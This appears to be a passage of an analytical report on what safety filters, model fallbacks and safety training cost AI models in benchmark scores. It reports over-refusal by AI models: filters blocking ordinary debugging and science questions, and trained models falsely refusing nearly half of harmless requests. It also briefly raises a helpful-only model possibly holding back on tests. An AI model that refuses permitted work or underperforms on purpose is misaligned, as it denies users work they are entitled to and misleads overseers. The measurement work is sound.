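Results for a later model also suggest that flagged tasks are unusual. On the results page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the AI benchmarking company Vals AI reports that Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallbacks to Opus models, and 79.03% when Vals counted every task that needed a fallback as a failure. Fallbacks occurred in 23 of 267 runs. The scores imply that 16 of those 23 runs succeeded (70%), compared with 211 of the other 244 (86%). The sample is small and can't show whether the flagged tasks were harder for every model or only for the fallback models.

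Another possible cause is the switch itself. Opus 4.8 has to continue a half-finished task, with files it didn't write and a plan it might not have produced, and it has less time if the task has a time limit. The switch could also help if Fable 5 has already done the hardest part.

Blocks can come well into a task. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, tested Fable 5.1 on several biology benchmarks and found that on most of them, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these cases, it had opened a data file in a format common in single-cell biology. LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback so that this work isn't lost. Measuring how much capability is lost in the switch would require giving Opus 4.8 the same flagged tasks from the beginning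 and comparing the results.

The gap could also be partly due to chance. For a score p from n independent pass-or-fail trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 445 trials, this is about 1.5 points for Mythos 5 and 1.7 for Fable 5. The standard error of the difference is √(1.5² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.3 points, so a 95% interval for the loss runs from about −0.8 to 8.2 points. The result is therefore compatible with no loss, the predicted loss of 1.1 points, or a much larger loss.

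The estimate probably overstates the uncertainty for these particular tasks, because the trials were repeated attempts at the same 89 problems. If both models always solved 70 of them and all the uncertainty lay in the other 19, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 1.5 points. A loss of 3.7 points would then be hard to attribute to chance, although the 2.6 points beyond the formula's prediction would still be borderline.

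The uncertainty is greater for other command-line tasks. Fable 5 attempted each problem five times, so the 93 flagged trials could come from as few as 19 problems, and a different set of problems might give a quite different loss. The filters probably lowered Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench, and by more than a random mixture would, but the data don't support a precise figure.

### How outside evaluators scored refusals

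Independent evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5 because Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners, so they tested Fable 5. When Fable 5 declined a task, each evaluator had to choose whether to let Opus 4.8 answer, count the task as a failure, or leave it out. This choice sometimes affected the score more than the difference between two generations of models did.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company that helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before release, let Opus 4.8 answer when a fallback was triggered. Fable 5 ranked first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9, about five points ahead of the best model from any other developer. About 8% of tasks triggered a fallback, and most of these were science questions. That is higher than the share of sessions with a fallback in Anthropic's own data, but the two figures are hard to compare because the index has many more difficult science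 questions than most people ask.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than seven points above Opus 4.8, with fallbacks on 9% of tasks. A rearranged formula gives a rough estimate of the loss without any access to Mythos 5:

loss = (B − O) × f / (1 − f)

With a lead of 7 points and f = 0.09, the loss is about 0.7 points. This estimate assumes that the flagged questions are typical. For Terminal-Bench, where Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 1.6 points, the same calculation gives a loss of 0.4 points, but the measured loss was 3.7. An outsider can therefore use this method to show that a blended score comes mostly from the stronger model, but not to rule out a loss larger than the estimate.

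According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Fable 5 API refused so many questions related to biology and cybersecurity that Vals used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. With this fallback, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals counted the refusals as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th.

The 37.6 points between these scores are the questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. If Opus answered the refused questions about as accurately as the combined system answered the whole test, Fable 5 refused about 40% of the test's questions. Still, the score with fallback is less than a point below the 94.1% that Anthropic measured for Mythos 5. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but there is little sign that the fallback lowered the score. GPQA has become easy enough for strong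 models that replacing one with another barely changes the score.

Both GPQA scores describe performance a customer could have received in June. The higher score applies to Anthropic app users and developers who had set up a fallback, and the lower one to developers who hadn't. The lower score is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of science, because refusing a question is different from getting it wrong.

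Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall Vals Index score only from about 75.1% to 74.9%. Vals found that fallbacks mainly affected four of its tests, so a reader who checked only the index could easily have missed the problem with science questions.

Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no content-policy blocks, but still called the results a "middling performance". A disappointing score can therefore have causes other than a filter, so evaluators need to check for blocks before blaming one.

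The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* attributes this to Anthropic's rule that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. This safeguard does not change the model's answers. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect new attacks and reduce false positives, and would not train new models on it.

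### Checking the Agents' Last Exam figures

The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are professional assignments such as processing financial filings or designing circuit boards, and a pass requires full credit. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports these results:

- Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone.
- The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8.
- The combined pass rate was 22.0%.
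- Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks.

These four numbers are inconsistent. If 35% of the tasks had fallen back, the combined rate would be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 ≈ 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% requires a fallback share of (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6), or about 15%.

The benchmark's own paper, *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), supports the combined figure. It reports overall pass rates of 22.0% for Fable 5 in Claude Code, 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in the same tool, and 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Codex. Its main results don't separate the tasks by fallback, so any error is in the reported breakdown. The 35% may count something broader, such as every task with at least one flag, including some that Fable 5 finished. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a newer leaderboard with 122 tasks, doesn't list Fable 5, so it can't resolve the discrepancy.

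The estimated loss depends on the share of tasks assumed to be diverted. If Fable 5 would also have passed 22.8% of the diverted tasks, the filters lower its score by 0.8 points at a share of 15% and by 1.8 points at 35%. On the public test, which has 152 distinct tasks, those losses equal about one task and about three tasks.

GPT-5.5's results suggest that Fable 5 did worse on the diverted tasks because of the change of model, not because those tasks were harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares Fable 5's 22.8% on the tasks that weren't diverted with 23.8% for GPT-5.5, apparently on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% overall, so it must have done at least as well on the diverted tasks as on the rest. However, a few lucky passes could produce the same pattern.

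In the paper, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 also varied by task set. On 67 tasks within reach of current models, Fable 5 passed 34.3% and Opus 4.8 passed 26.9%. On 55 tasks chosen to cover every field, Fable 5 passed 20.9% and Opus 4.8 passed 10.9%. Both models scored zero on the 38 hardest tasks, so a fallback could not have lowered the pass rate on those.

### A stricter filter in July

Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 before restoring access on July 1, so the model's performance can also be compared with and without it. Mercor, a company that supplies expert data for training and testing AI, tested the model in June and again after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea of how much capability is lost to the classifier's extra false positives.

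Claude Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering test, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. In June, Mercor had published *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). After the change, the model led Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points.

Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults from the records of a running system, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other half of the test, which involved connecting software systems, it fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. Both kinds of task are ordinary engineering, but diagnosing faults involves searching for weaknesses in a malfunctioning system, which a cautious security filter could easily misclassify as an attack.

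On Mercor's other test, which covers law, investment banking and consulting, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3% after the change, well within the margin of error. A lawyer would have had no reason to think the model had become worse, but an engineer who mostly debugs production systems could have lost much of the benefit of using Fable 5.

The comparison is less controlled than the one between Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks fell back, and something else in the service could have changed between the two tests. But the classifier is by far the most likely cause, because Anthropic had warned of more false positives in coding and debugging, and the loss appeared in debugging but not in professional services.

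### Later models and other developers

Anthropic has since changed both its filters and its fallback models, so the June figures don't apply to current versions. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Vals AI again published two sets of scores, one with fallbacks allowed and one with fallbacks counted as failures. Counting them as failures lowered the Vals Index score from 67.87% to 66.85%. The score on a legal research test also fell by about a point, so the filters occasionally affect work that seems unrelated to biology or security.

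The largest effect was on SRE Bench, where 195 of 262 tasks needed a fallback. The score was 22.90% with the fallbacks and 10.69% without them. These percentages imply that Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and that the fallbacks passed 32 of the other 195 (16%). If the model could have matched its 42% on every task, the filters lowered the score by about 19 points even with the fallbacks. However, the tasks that the filters let through may well have been easier.

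Vals also tested Fable 5.1 on its RSI Index, in which a model does language model research and development on its own. Anthropic restricts similar work, yet Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, ahead of Opus 5 with 32.10%. That lead would be very unlikely if the frontier development filter had sent most of the work to Opus 5.

A better fallback model also reduces how much capability a filter takes away, even if the filter fires just as often. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 70% on CursorBench 3.2, a programming test, and Fable 5 scored 70.5%. If 20% of these tasks fell back from Fable 5 to Opus 5, the expected loss would be 0.1 points. Security researchers don't benefit in the same way, because their flagged requests still go to the older Opus 4.8. Using Opus 5 instead would close only part of the gap, since Anthropic found that it was better than Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity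 but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it identified.

Differences between models on a public leaderboard are much weaker evidence. Snorkel AI lists Fable 5.1 at 40.0% and Opus 5.5 at 63.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test based on researchers' own work. This 23-point gap is not good evidence that Fable's biology filter lowered its score, because Opus 5.5 is a newer model with similar biology restrictions, and the leaderboard doesn't list fallback rates for either model.

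The closest figures from another developer are OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra, which completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit by default and 92% for vetted defenders. That gap is even wider than Anthropic's on the Firefox test. But the figures cover only one kind of request and measure how often Astra completed it rather than how well it performed on a range of tasks, so they don't show how much capability an ordinary programmer loses to Astra's safeguards.

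### Small average losses and large individual ones

The formula also applies to each field separately, and a user's average loss is the sum of these losses weighted by the share of their work in each field. The next table compares three kinds of work using Anthropic's scores. It uses the measured loss for software repairs and assumes that every biology and exploit task falls back to Opus 4.8, which is close to how Fable 5's filters worked at launch.

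| Kind of work | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Loss with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Pro) | 80.3% | 69.2% | 0.3 points |
| Hard biology problems (BioMystery Bench) | 46.1% | 40% | 6.1 points |
| Browser exploits (Firefox 147) | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |

Suppose a programmer and a security researcher use the same model with the same filter. If 999 of the programmer's thousand tasks resemble the software repairs and one is an exploit, the average loss is about 0.4 points, too small to notice. If exploits make up 80% of the researcher's work and software repairs the rest, the average loss is about 64 points.

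Biology falls between these cases. Fable 5's first biology filter was extremely broad, but Opus 4.8 could answer many of the filtered questions nearly as well as Fable 5. The loss was probably larger in open-ended research than the table shows. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. A student who asked Fable 5 about cell division in June therefore lost very little when Opus answered, but a researcher looking for a new idea may have lost most of the newer model's advantage.

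Without a fallback, O is zero and the loss is f × M, so even an easy question earns nothing when the filter blocks it. When Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests with Fable 5 set to block requests rather than pass them to another model, Fable 5 made no progress. A fallback to Opus 4.8 would have helped very little with the exploits, but on GPQA it recovered nearly all of the score lost to refusals.

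## Whether safety training weakens the model itself

Comparing Claude Mythos 5 with Claude Fable 5 shows what filters cost, but not what safety training may have cost, because both versions share the weights that the training changed. Measuring that loss requires scores for one model before and after safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax this way. If J₀ is the model's score on ordinary reasoning problems before the training and J₁ its score afterwards, the tax is

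T = max(0, J₀ − J₁).

A model that falls from 63.4% to 56.3% has a tax of 7.1 points, and a model that improves has a tax of zero. The tax depends on which problems go into the score. A model that loses ten points in programming and gains ten in mathematics has no tax on the average of the two, even though it has become worse at programming.

People often use "safety tax" to mean refusal and hedging as well as lost skill. Suppose a chemistry teacher asks how to dispose of old acid. The model may refuse, although it knows the answer, or hedge, giving so many warnings that the teacher can't tell what to do. If it has lost skill, it tries to answer but gets the chemistry wrong. Rewording the question can often get around a refusal or a hedge, but it doesn't restore lost skill. Benchmarks that mark refusals as wrong answers can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of skill, and multiple-choice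 tests mostly miss hedging.

### Early evidence, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Askell, Bai and colleagues described a general concern that aligned models might be weaker than unaligned ones, and tested it in a very mild form in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave models of different sizes a long prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two programming tests, the prompt made small models noticeably worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). On Lambada, a language test, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes, though changes in the test's formatting affected scores much more.

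None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, so this was not a test of refusal training. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might weaken the model.

OpenAI found a much larger loss the following year, when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the resulting InstructGPT models scored worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. The researchers reduced the losses by mixing ordinary text from the original training data into the RLHF stage. The table shows scores for the largest model.

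| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), with examples in the prompt | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), with examples | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation, with examples | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |

The remedy worked well when the prompt contained worked examples, but on DROP without examples it recovered only about two of the 14 lost points. Still, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time on the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent.

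These losses are weak evidence about safety training, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness in the training data, and the model would still follow some harmful instructions. The paper does contain a clear case of hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several factors. The researchers suspected that the model tended to hedge partly because they had told the people ranking answers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

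OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model, which had only learned to predict text, with the version trained using RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, the two did equally well on average, scoring 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Other researchers with access to the base model found a small loss in medicine. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the base model scored 3–5% higher than the released one in tests on 14 medical datasets. An average over many exams can hide a loss of that size in one subject.

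RLHF also affected GPT-4's calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. *SuperHF* (2023) cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF can significantly hurt calibration. A model can lose calibration and still get just as many answers right, but users then have less reason to trust its confidence. In *SuperHF*'s own experiments, however, RLHF slightly improved the calibration of LLaMA, an open model from Meta.

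### The unicorn

The best-known evidence for a safety tax comes from Sébastien Bubeck, then a researcher at Microsoft, who remarked that GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn got worse when OpenAI trained the model for safety. The model drew by writing code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bubeck had used GPT-4 before the public could. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, describes an early version that OpenAI was still developing.

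People added to the story as they repeated it. A commenter in a forum thread reproduced on Hacker Q&A wrote that GPT-4 had become less competent the more OpenAI worked on aligning it, and guessed that the trend was continuing. Another suggested that this happened because a model that learns to sort every request into "acceptable" and "not acceptable" loses information about unrelated subjects that end up in the same category.

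Bubeck's remark is first-hand evidence that one skill got worse during development, but it can't support a general trend. The quality of the same model's unicorns can vary between attempts, and OpenAI may have changed other things at the same time. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the development versions. The exam results also count against a broad decline, although exams test very different skills from drawing with code.

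### The 2025 experiment on reasoning models

Researchers can run a controlled test on open models by training them and comparing the results. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained each of three open models to refuse harmful requests, using two different datasets. The models had 32 billion parameters each and came from the same Qwen model, and other teams had already trained them to reason at length.

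In the SafeChain dataset, the model reasons at length about a harmful request before declining it. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful request with the fixed thought "I should not answer this question!" and a short refusal. The researchers trained on about 1,000 examples from each dataset, going through them five times. They then asked 1,000 new harmful questions and measured harmfulness as the percentage of answers that a separate model judged harmful.

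The most detailed results are for a model called s1.1-32B (all in percent):

| Stage | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
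| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the average reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below the Qwen model's score before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points and left almost a third of the answers harmful. Its drop is also less certain, because AIME24 has only 30 problems and the ten-point drop there amounts to three of them.

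The other two models were tested only on GPQA, and their science scores did not fall in proportion to the gain in safety. DirectRefusal lowered both scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of the model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by only one point and that of the third model, LIMO, by about eight. It also slightly raised LIMO's share of harmful answers, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model's loss was small because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model and so probably resembled what the model would have written itself. Training on unfamiliar text may do more damage, whatever the text is about. A useful control would have been to train the models on 1,000 equally short, unfamiliar answers unrelated to safety.

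### How much of the loss was lost skill

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) later repeated the DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The trained model's GPQA score, 35.4%, was nearly the same as in the first experiment, but its MATH500 score was 74.4%, compared with 48.8%. Both teams started from a MATH500 score of about 92%, so the loss was about 43 points in the first experiment and about 18 in the second. The training settings were very similar, which suggests that the size of the loss depends heavily on details of the training run or the test.

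Some of the apparent loss in capability may be refusal. Xie and colleagues compared a smaller model's answers to mathematics problems before and after DirectRefusal training and found little overlap in wording. They attribute this to the model repeating learned safety phrases, such as "I should not answer this question". If the model used those phrases on mathematics problems, it was treating the problems like harmful requests, and a test would count each refusal as a failure of reasoning.

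The way the tests handle long answers may also affect the scores. Before any safety training, the same smaller model, s1.1-7B, scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the Qwen model it came from scored 57.4%. The test's 5,000-token limit may have cut off many of s1.1-7B's longer answers, or the scoring software may have been unable to read them. Either explanation is more plausible than that learning to reason erased half of the model's knowledge.

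The extra refusals are easy to see. On the harmless requests in XSTest that sound dangerous, s1.1-7B answered all of them before safety training with DirectRefusal and only 49.8% afterward. A user would reasonably call that model worse even if its mathematical ability had not declined.

### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

If unfamiliar text causes much of the damage, rewriting the safety examples should reduce it. Xie and colleagues call their version distribution-grounded refinement (DGR). Before training the model, they ask it to rewrite each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the instructions, they keep the original text. Then they train the model as before.

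The next table gives average scores, in percent, on four reasoning tests and on three tests of how often the model responds safely. The reasoning tests differ slightly between the two model sizes.

| Model and safety dataset | Reasoning before | After plain training | After DGR | Safety after plain training | Safety after DGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
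| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 97.0 | 93.9 |

DGR recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, but only about a fifth for STAR-1. The models still scored 8 to 16 points lower than before safety training. Some of the recovery also came with weaker safety. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the larger model responded safely 91.6% of the time with plain training but 82.0% with DGR.

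The most encouraging result came from combining DGR with a small adapter, an add-on that leaves the original weights fixed. This made at least one model, s1.1-7B, much safer without weakening its reasoning. Its rate of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and its reasoning score rose slightly, from 57.8% to 59.2%.

Safety training may not require many examples either. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already had the relevant knowledge and the training mainly activated it. But training on ten STAR-1 examples did not reliably teach the model when to refuse, as it then answered only 30.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

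Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim of North Carolina State University take a related approach inside the network, using the parts that contribute little to other work as an "alignment budget" for safety training. The university's announcement, *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, describes their hypothesis that current safety training teaches a simple choice between answering and refusing, which depends on a small number of neurons. This hypothesis is close to the forum commenter's idea of two categories but leads to the opposite prediction. If the choice needs few neurons, a model should be able to learn it without losing much else. The announcement says the method minimises the alignment tax but gives no figures.

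### Training for safety and reasoning together

SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning to train for safety and reasoning at the same time. At each step, it calculates one change to the weights that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning.

Each change is a list of numbers, one for each weight. For two weights, suppose the safety change is (3, −1) and the reasoning change is (−1, 1). Multiplying them number by number and adding the products gives 3 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −4, and the negative result means that they conflict. The method divides this by the squared length of the reasoning change, which is 2, and subtracts −2 times the reasoning change from the safety change:

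(3, −1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (1, 1).

The corrected change scores zero against the reasoning change, so a very small step in its direction should leave reasoning unaffected. Real training steps are larger, and Sun and colleagues prove only that the remaining loss stays below a limit that depends on step size. The calculation also protects only the kinds of reasoning represented in the training data.

They tested the method on three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with these averages (in percent):

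| Parameters | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.94 | 47.39 | 30.98 | 82.66 |
| 7 billion | 65.50 | 64.82 | 44.03 | 92.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.35 | 73.84 | 60.80 | 94.28 |

(The paper prints 65.80 for the 14-billion model's safety before training, but the individual scores average 60.80.)

The formula at the start of this section gives a tax of 0.68 points for the middle model and zero for the others. The middle model's drop was larger than this average on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, where its score fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. These percentages are consistent with 66 and 56 correct answers out of 166. The difference could be chance, but it could also be a real loss for programmers.

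The comparison also somewhat favors the method, because its training data include mathematics and programming problems, and gains from training on them could offset losses from the safety training. A model trained on the same reasoning problems without the safety examples would be a better baseline. Removing the correction step lowered the middle model's score on MATH500 from 93.06% to 90.60%, which suggests that the step helps somewhat.

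False refusals rose by much more than the 0.68-point tax. The middle model originally refused 4.67% of the harmless requests in three sets. After SAVeR² it refused 47.67%, or 22.33% when the researchers added harmless requests to the training data. The tax seems to belong to the version without this extra data, because the safety scores reported alongside the general results match that version. It kept nearly all of its measured skill, but many users would have found it far less helpful.

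### From open models to frontier models

The large losses in the 2025 experiment came from adding a short stage of training to a finished model. With DirectRefusal, that stage took about ten minutes on eight high-end chips. A company that downloads an open model and adds its own refusals could do the same damage without noticing unless it also tests reasoning.

This evidence is less relevant to frontier developers, who control all of training. DeepSeek described the final stage of R1's training as improving the model's helpfulness and harmlessness while also refining its reasoning. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of such a process and acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

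The nearest test at frontier scale is SAVeR²'s largest run, which used DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so if the researchers used all of them, the 1.3-point drop is probably not due to chance. It is also much smaller than the losses from DirectRefusal. But MMLU is the only general test in the paper's comparison of models at this size, so the result doesn't cover mathematics and programming, where the smaller models' scores changed most.

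Commercial incentives make large losses on well-known benchmarks unlikely. A developer who saw a 30-point drop in mathematics would presumably fix it before release, as OpenAI tried to do with InstructGPT's losses. Small losses, and losses in skills the developer doesn't test, could more easily remain in the released model.

Comparing a base model with its released version doesn't show whether safety training weakened it, because companies make many other changes between the two. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares base and released versions of Meta's open models on forecasting tasks. It notes that the difference combines the effects of RLHF, instruction training, safety filtering and changes to the format of answers, and that Meta does not publish the versions in between. Similarly, the medical results for GPT-4 show that something after the first stage of training lowered the scores,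 but not that it was the safety training.

### Removing knowledge

Safety training mostly suppresses knowledge, so a developer who wants stronger protection can instead remove all of the model's knowledge of one field, ideally without weakening it in others.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes one such method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive field. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the next word, but only the virology module's weights can change. What it learns about viruses therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete.

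The researchers built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Each module can be present or absent, so a single training run produces 2⁴ = 16 models. A developer could give vetted virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. Filtering the training data would achieve something similar, but would require training a separate model for each combination.

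Deleting a module removed the ability about as thoroughly as filtering the material out of the training data. An attacker who retrained the model on a small amount of harmful text found the knowledge about as hard to recover in either case. By contrast, a technique meant to make a finished model forget only suppressed the knowledge, and a little further training restored it.

Anthropic reports that deletion did not reduce general performance, but its announcement gives no numbers. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they completed tasks, and the largest model had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. For instance, explaining how a vaccine works may require much of the same biology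 as explaining how a virus could evade it.

Users could find a missing module harder to notice than a filter. When a classifier flags a request, the provider can report it, but a model without virology knowledge may attempt an answer and get it wrong. Deleting the module would also lower the model's underlying capability, because the knowledge would no longer be in the weights. A provider using this method would need to tell users which fields were missing, since the model might not be able to.

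### The comparison that developers could publish

The most direct way to test whether safety training weakens a frontier model would be to compare the released version with a helpful-only version whose training was otherwise identical. Developers rarely publish general scores for the two versions side by side. Anthropic and OpenAI have used helpful-only versions in biology tests, but those tests provide little evidence about whether safety training affects everyday programming or mathematics.

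A useful comparison would report refusals separately from mistakes. If wrong answers and refusals both score zero, a model's score is the share of questions it attempts multiplied by its accuracy on them. Suppose the helpful-only version attempts every question and gets 80% right. If the released version attempts 95% and also gets 80% of those right, it scores 76%, and refusals explain the whole four-point gap. If it gets only 76% of the attempted questions right, it scores 72.2%, and the further 3.8 points look like lost skill. This assumes that the refused questions are about as difficult as the rest, which the developer could check by measuring the helpful-only version's accuracy on the refused questions.

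For this comparison to be reliable, the developer would have to give both versions the same training apart from safety, and repeat the tests enough times to distinguish a small loss from chance. It would also have to check that the helpful-only version wasn't holding back, as Anthropic's sometimes considered doing, because that would make the safety tax look smaller than it is.

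## Other reasons a model seems to get worse

When a model that worked well last month starts to fail, a hidden safeguard is only one possible cause. Developers have explained several such declines in detail, and most of the causes they found were bugs in the serving software or changes to settings, unrelated to safety. In other cases the model may not have changed at all. Anyone who blames a safeguard has to rule out these explanations first.

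### A new version under the same name

A provider can replace a model and keep its name. In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and a widely shared study seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 improved on questions that require combining several facts but made more formatting mistakes in code. It also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, which is the only one of these changes that looks like a stricter safeguard.

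In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. A model acquires its abilities in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap, happens regularly, and can bring out or suppress those abilities.

The first version of the study used 500 numbers, all of them prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version usually carried out the divisions needed to check. On a test made up only of primes, a model that changes its default guess can fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero without losing any skill. The code test had a similar flaw. It checked whether the answer would run unedited, so the June version lost points for adding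 text around the program, whether or not the program was correct.

The 84% and 51% figures come from an expanded version of the study. If that version used equal numbers of primes and composites, a change in the model's default guess can't explain the whole fall, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% whichever answer it gives. Narayanan and Kapoor had also left out composites with factors below 30, which are the easiest to recognise, so the March version of the model may have had some skill that their test missed. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

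A change in a model's behaviour can hurt users even if the model can still do the same task with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people work hard to find prompts that suit a model, and those prompts can stop working with a new version.

A model can change while its name stays the same. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through an API name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test.

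A service can also switch models to manage demand. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a limit of 160 GPT-5.5 messages per three hours for some ChatGPT subscribers, after which ChatGPT switched them to a "mini" model. OpenAI documented the switch in a help article, but Vaughan reports that the interface did not show it. A subscriber who reached the limit while asking about chemistry could easily have blamed a chemistry filter for the weaker answers.

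### The three bugs of August 2025

In August 2025 a growing number of Claude users reported worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three overlapping bugs.

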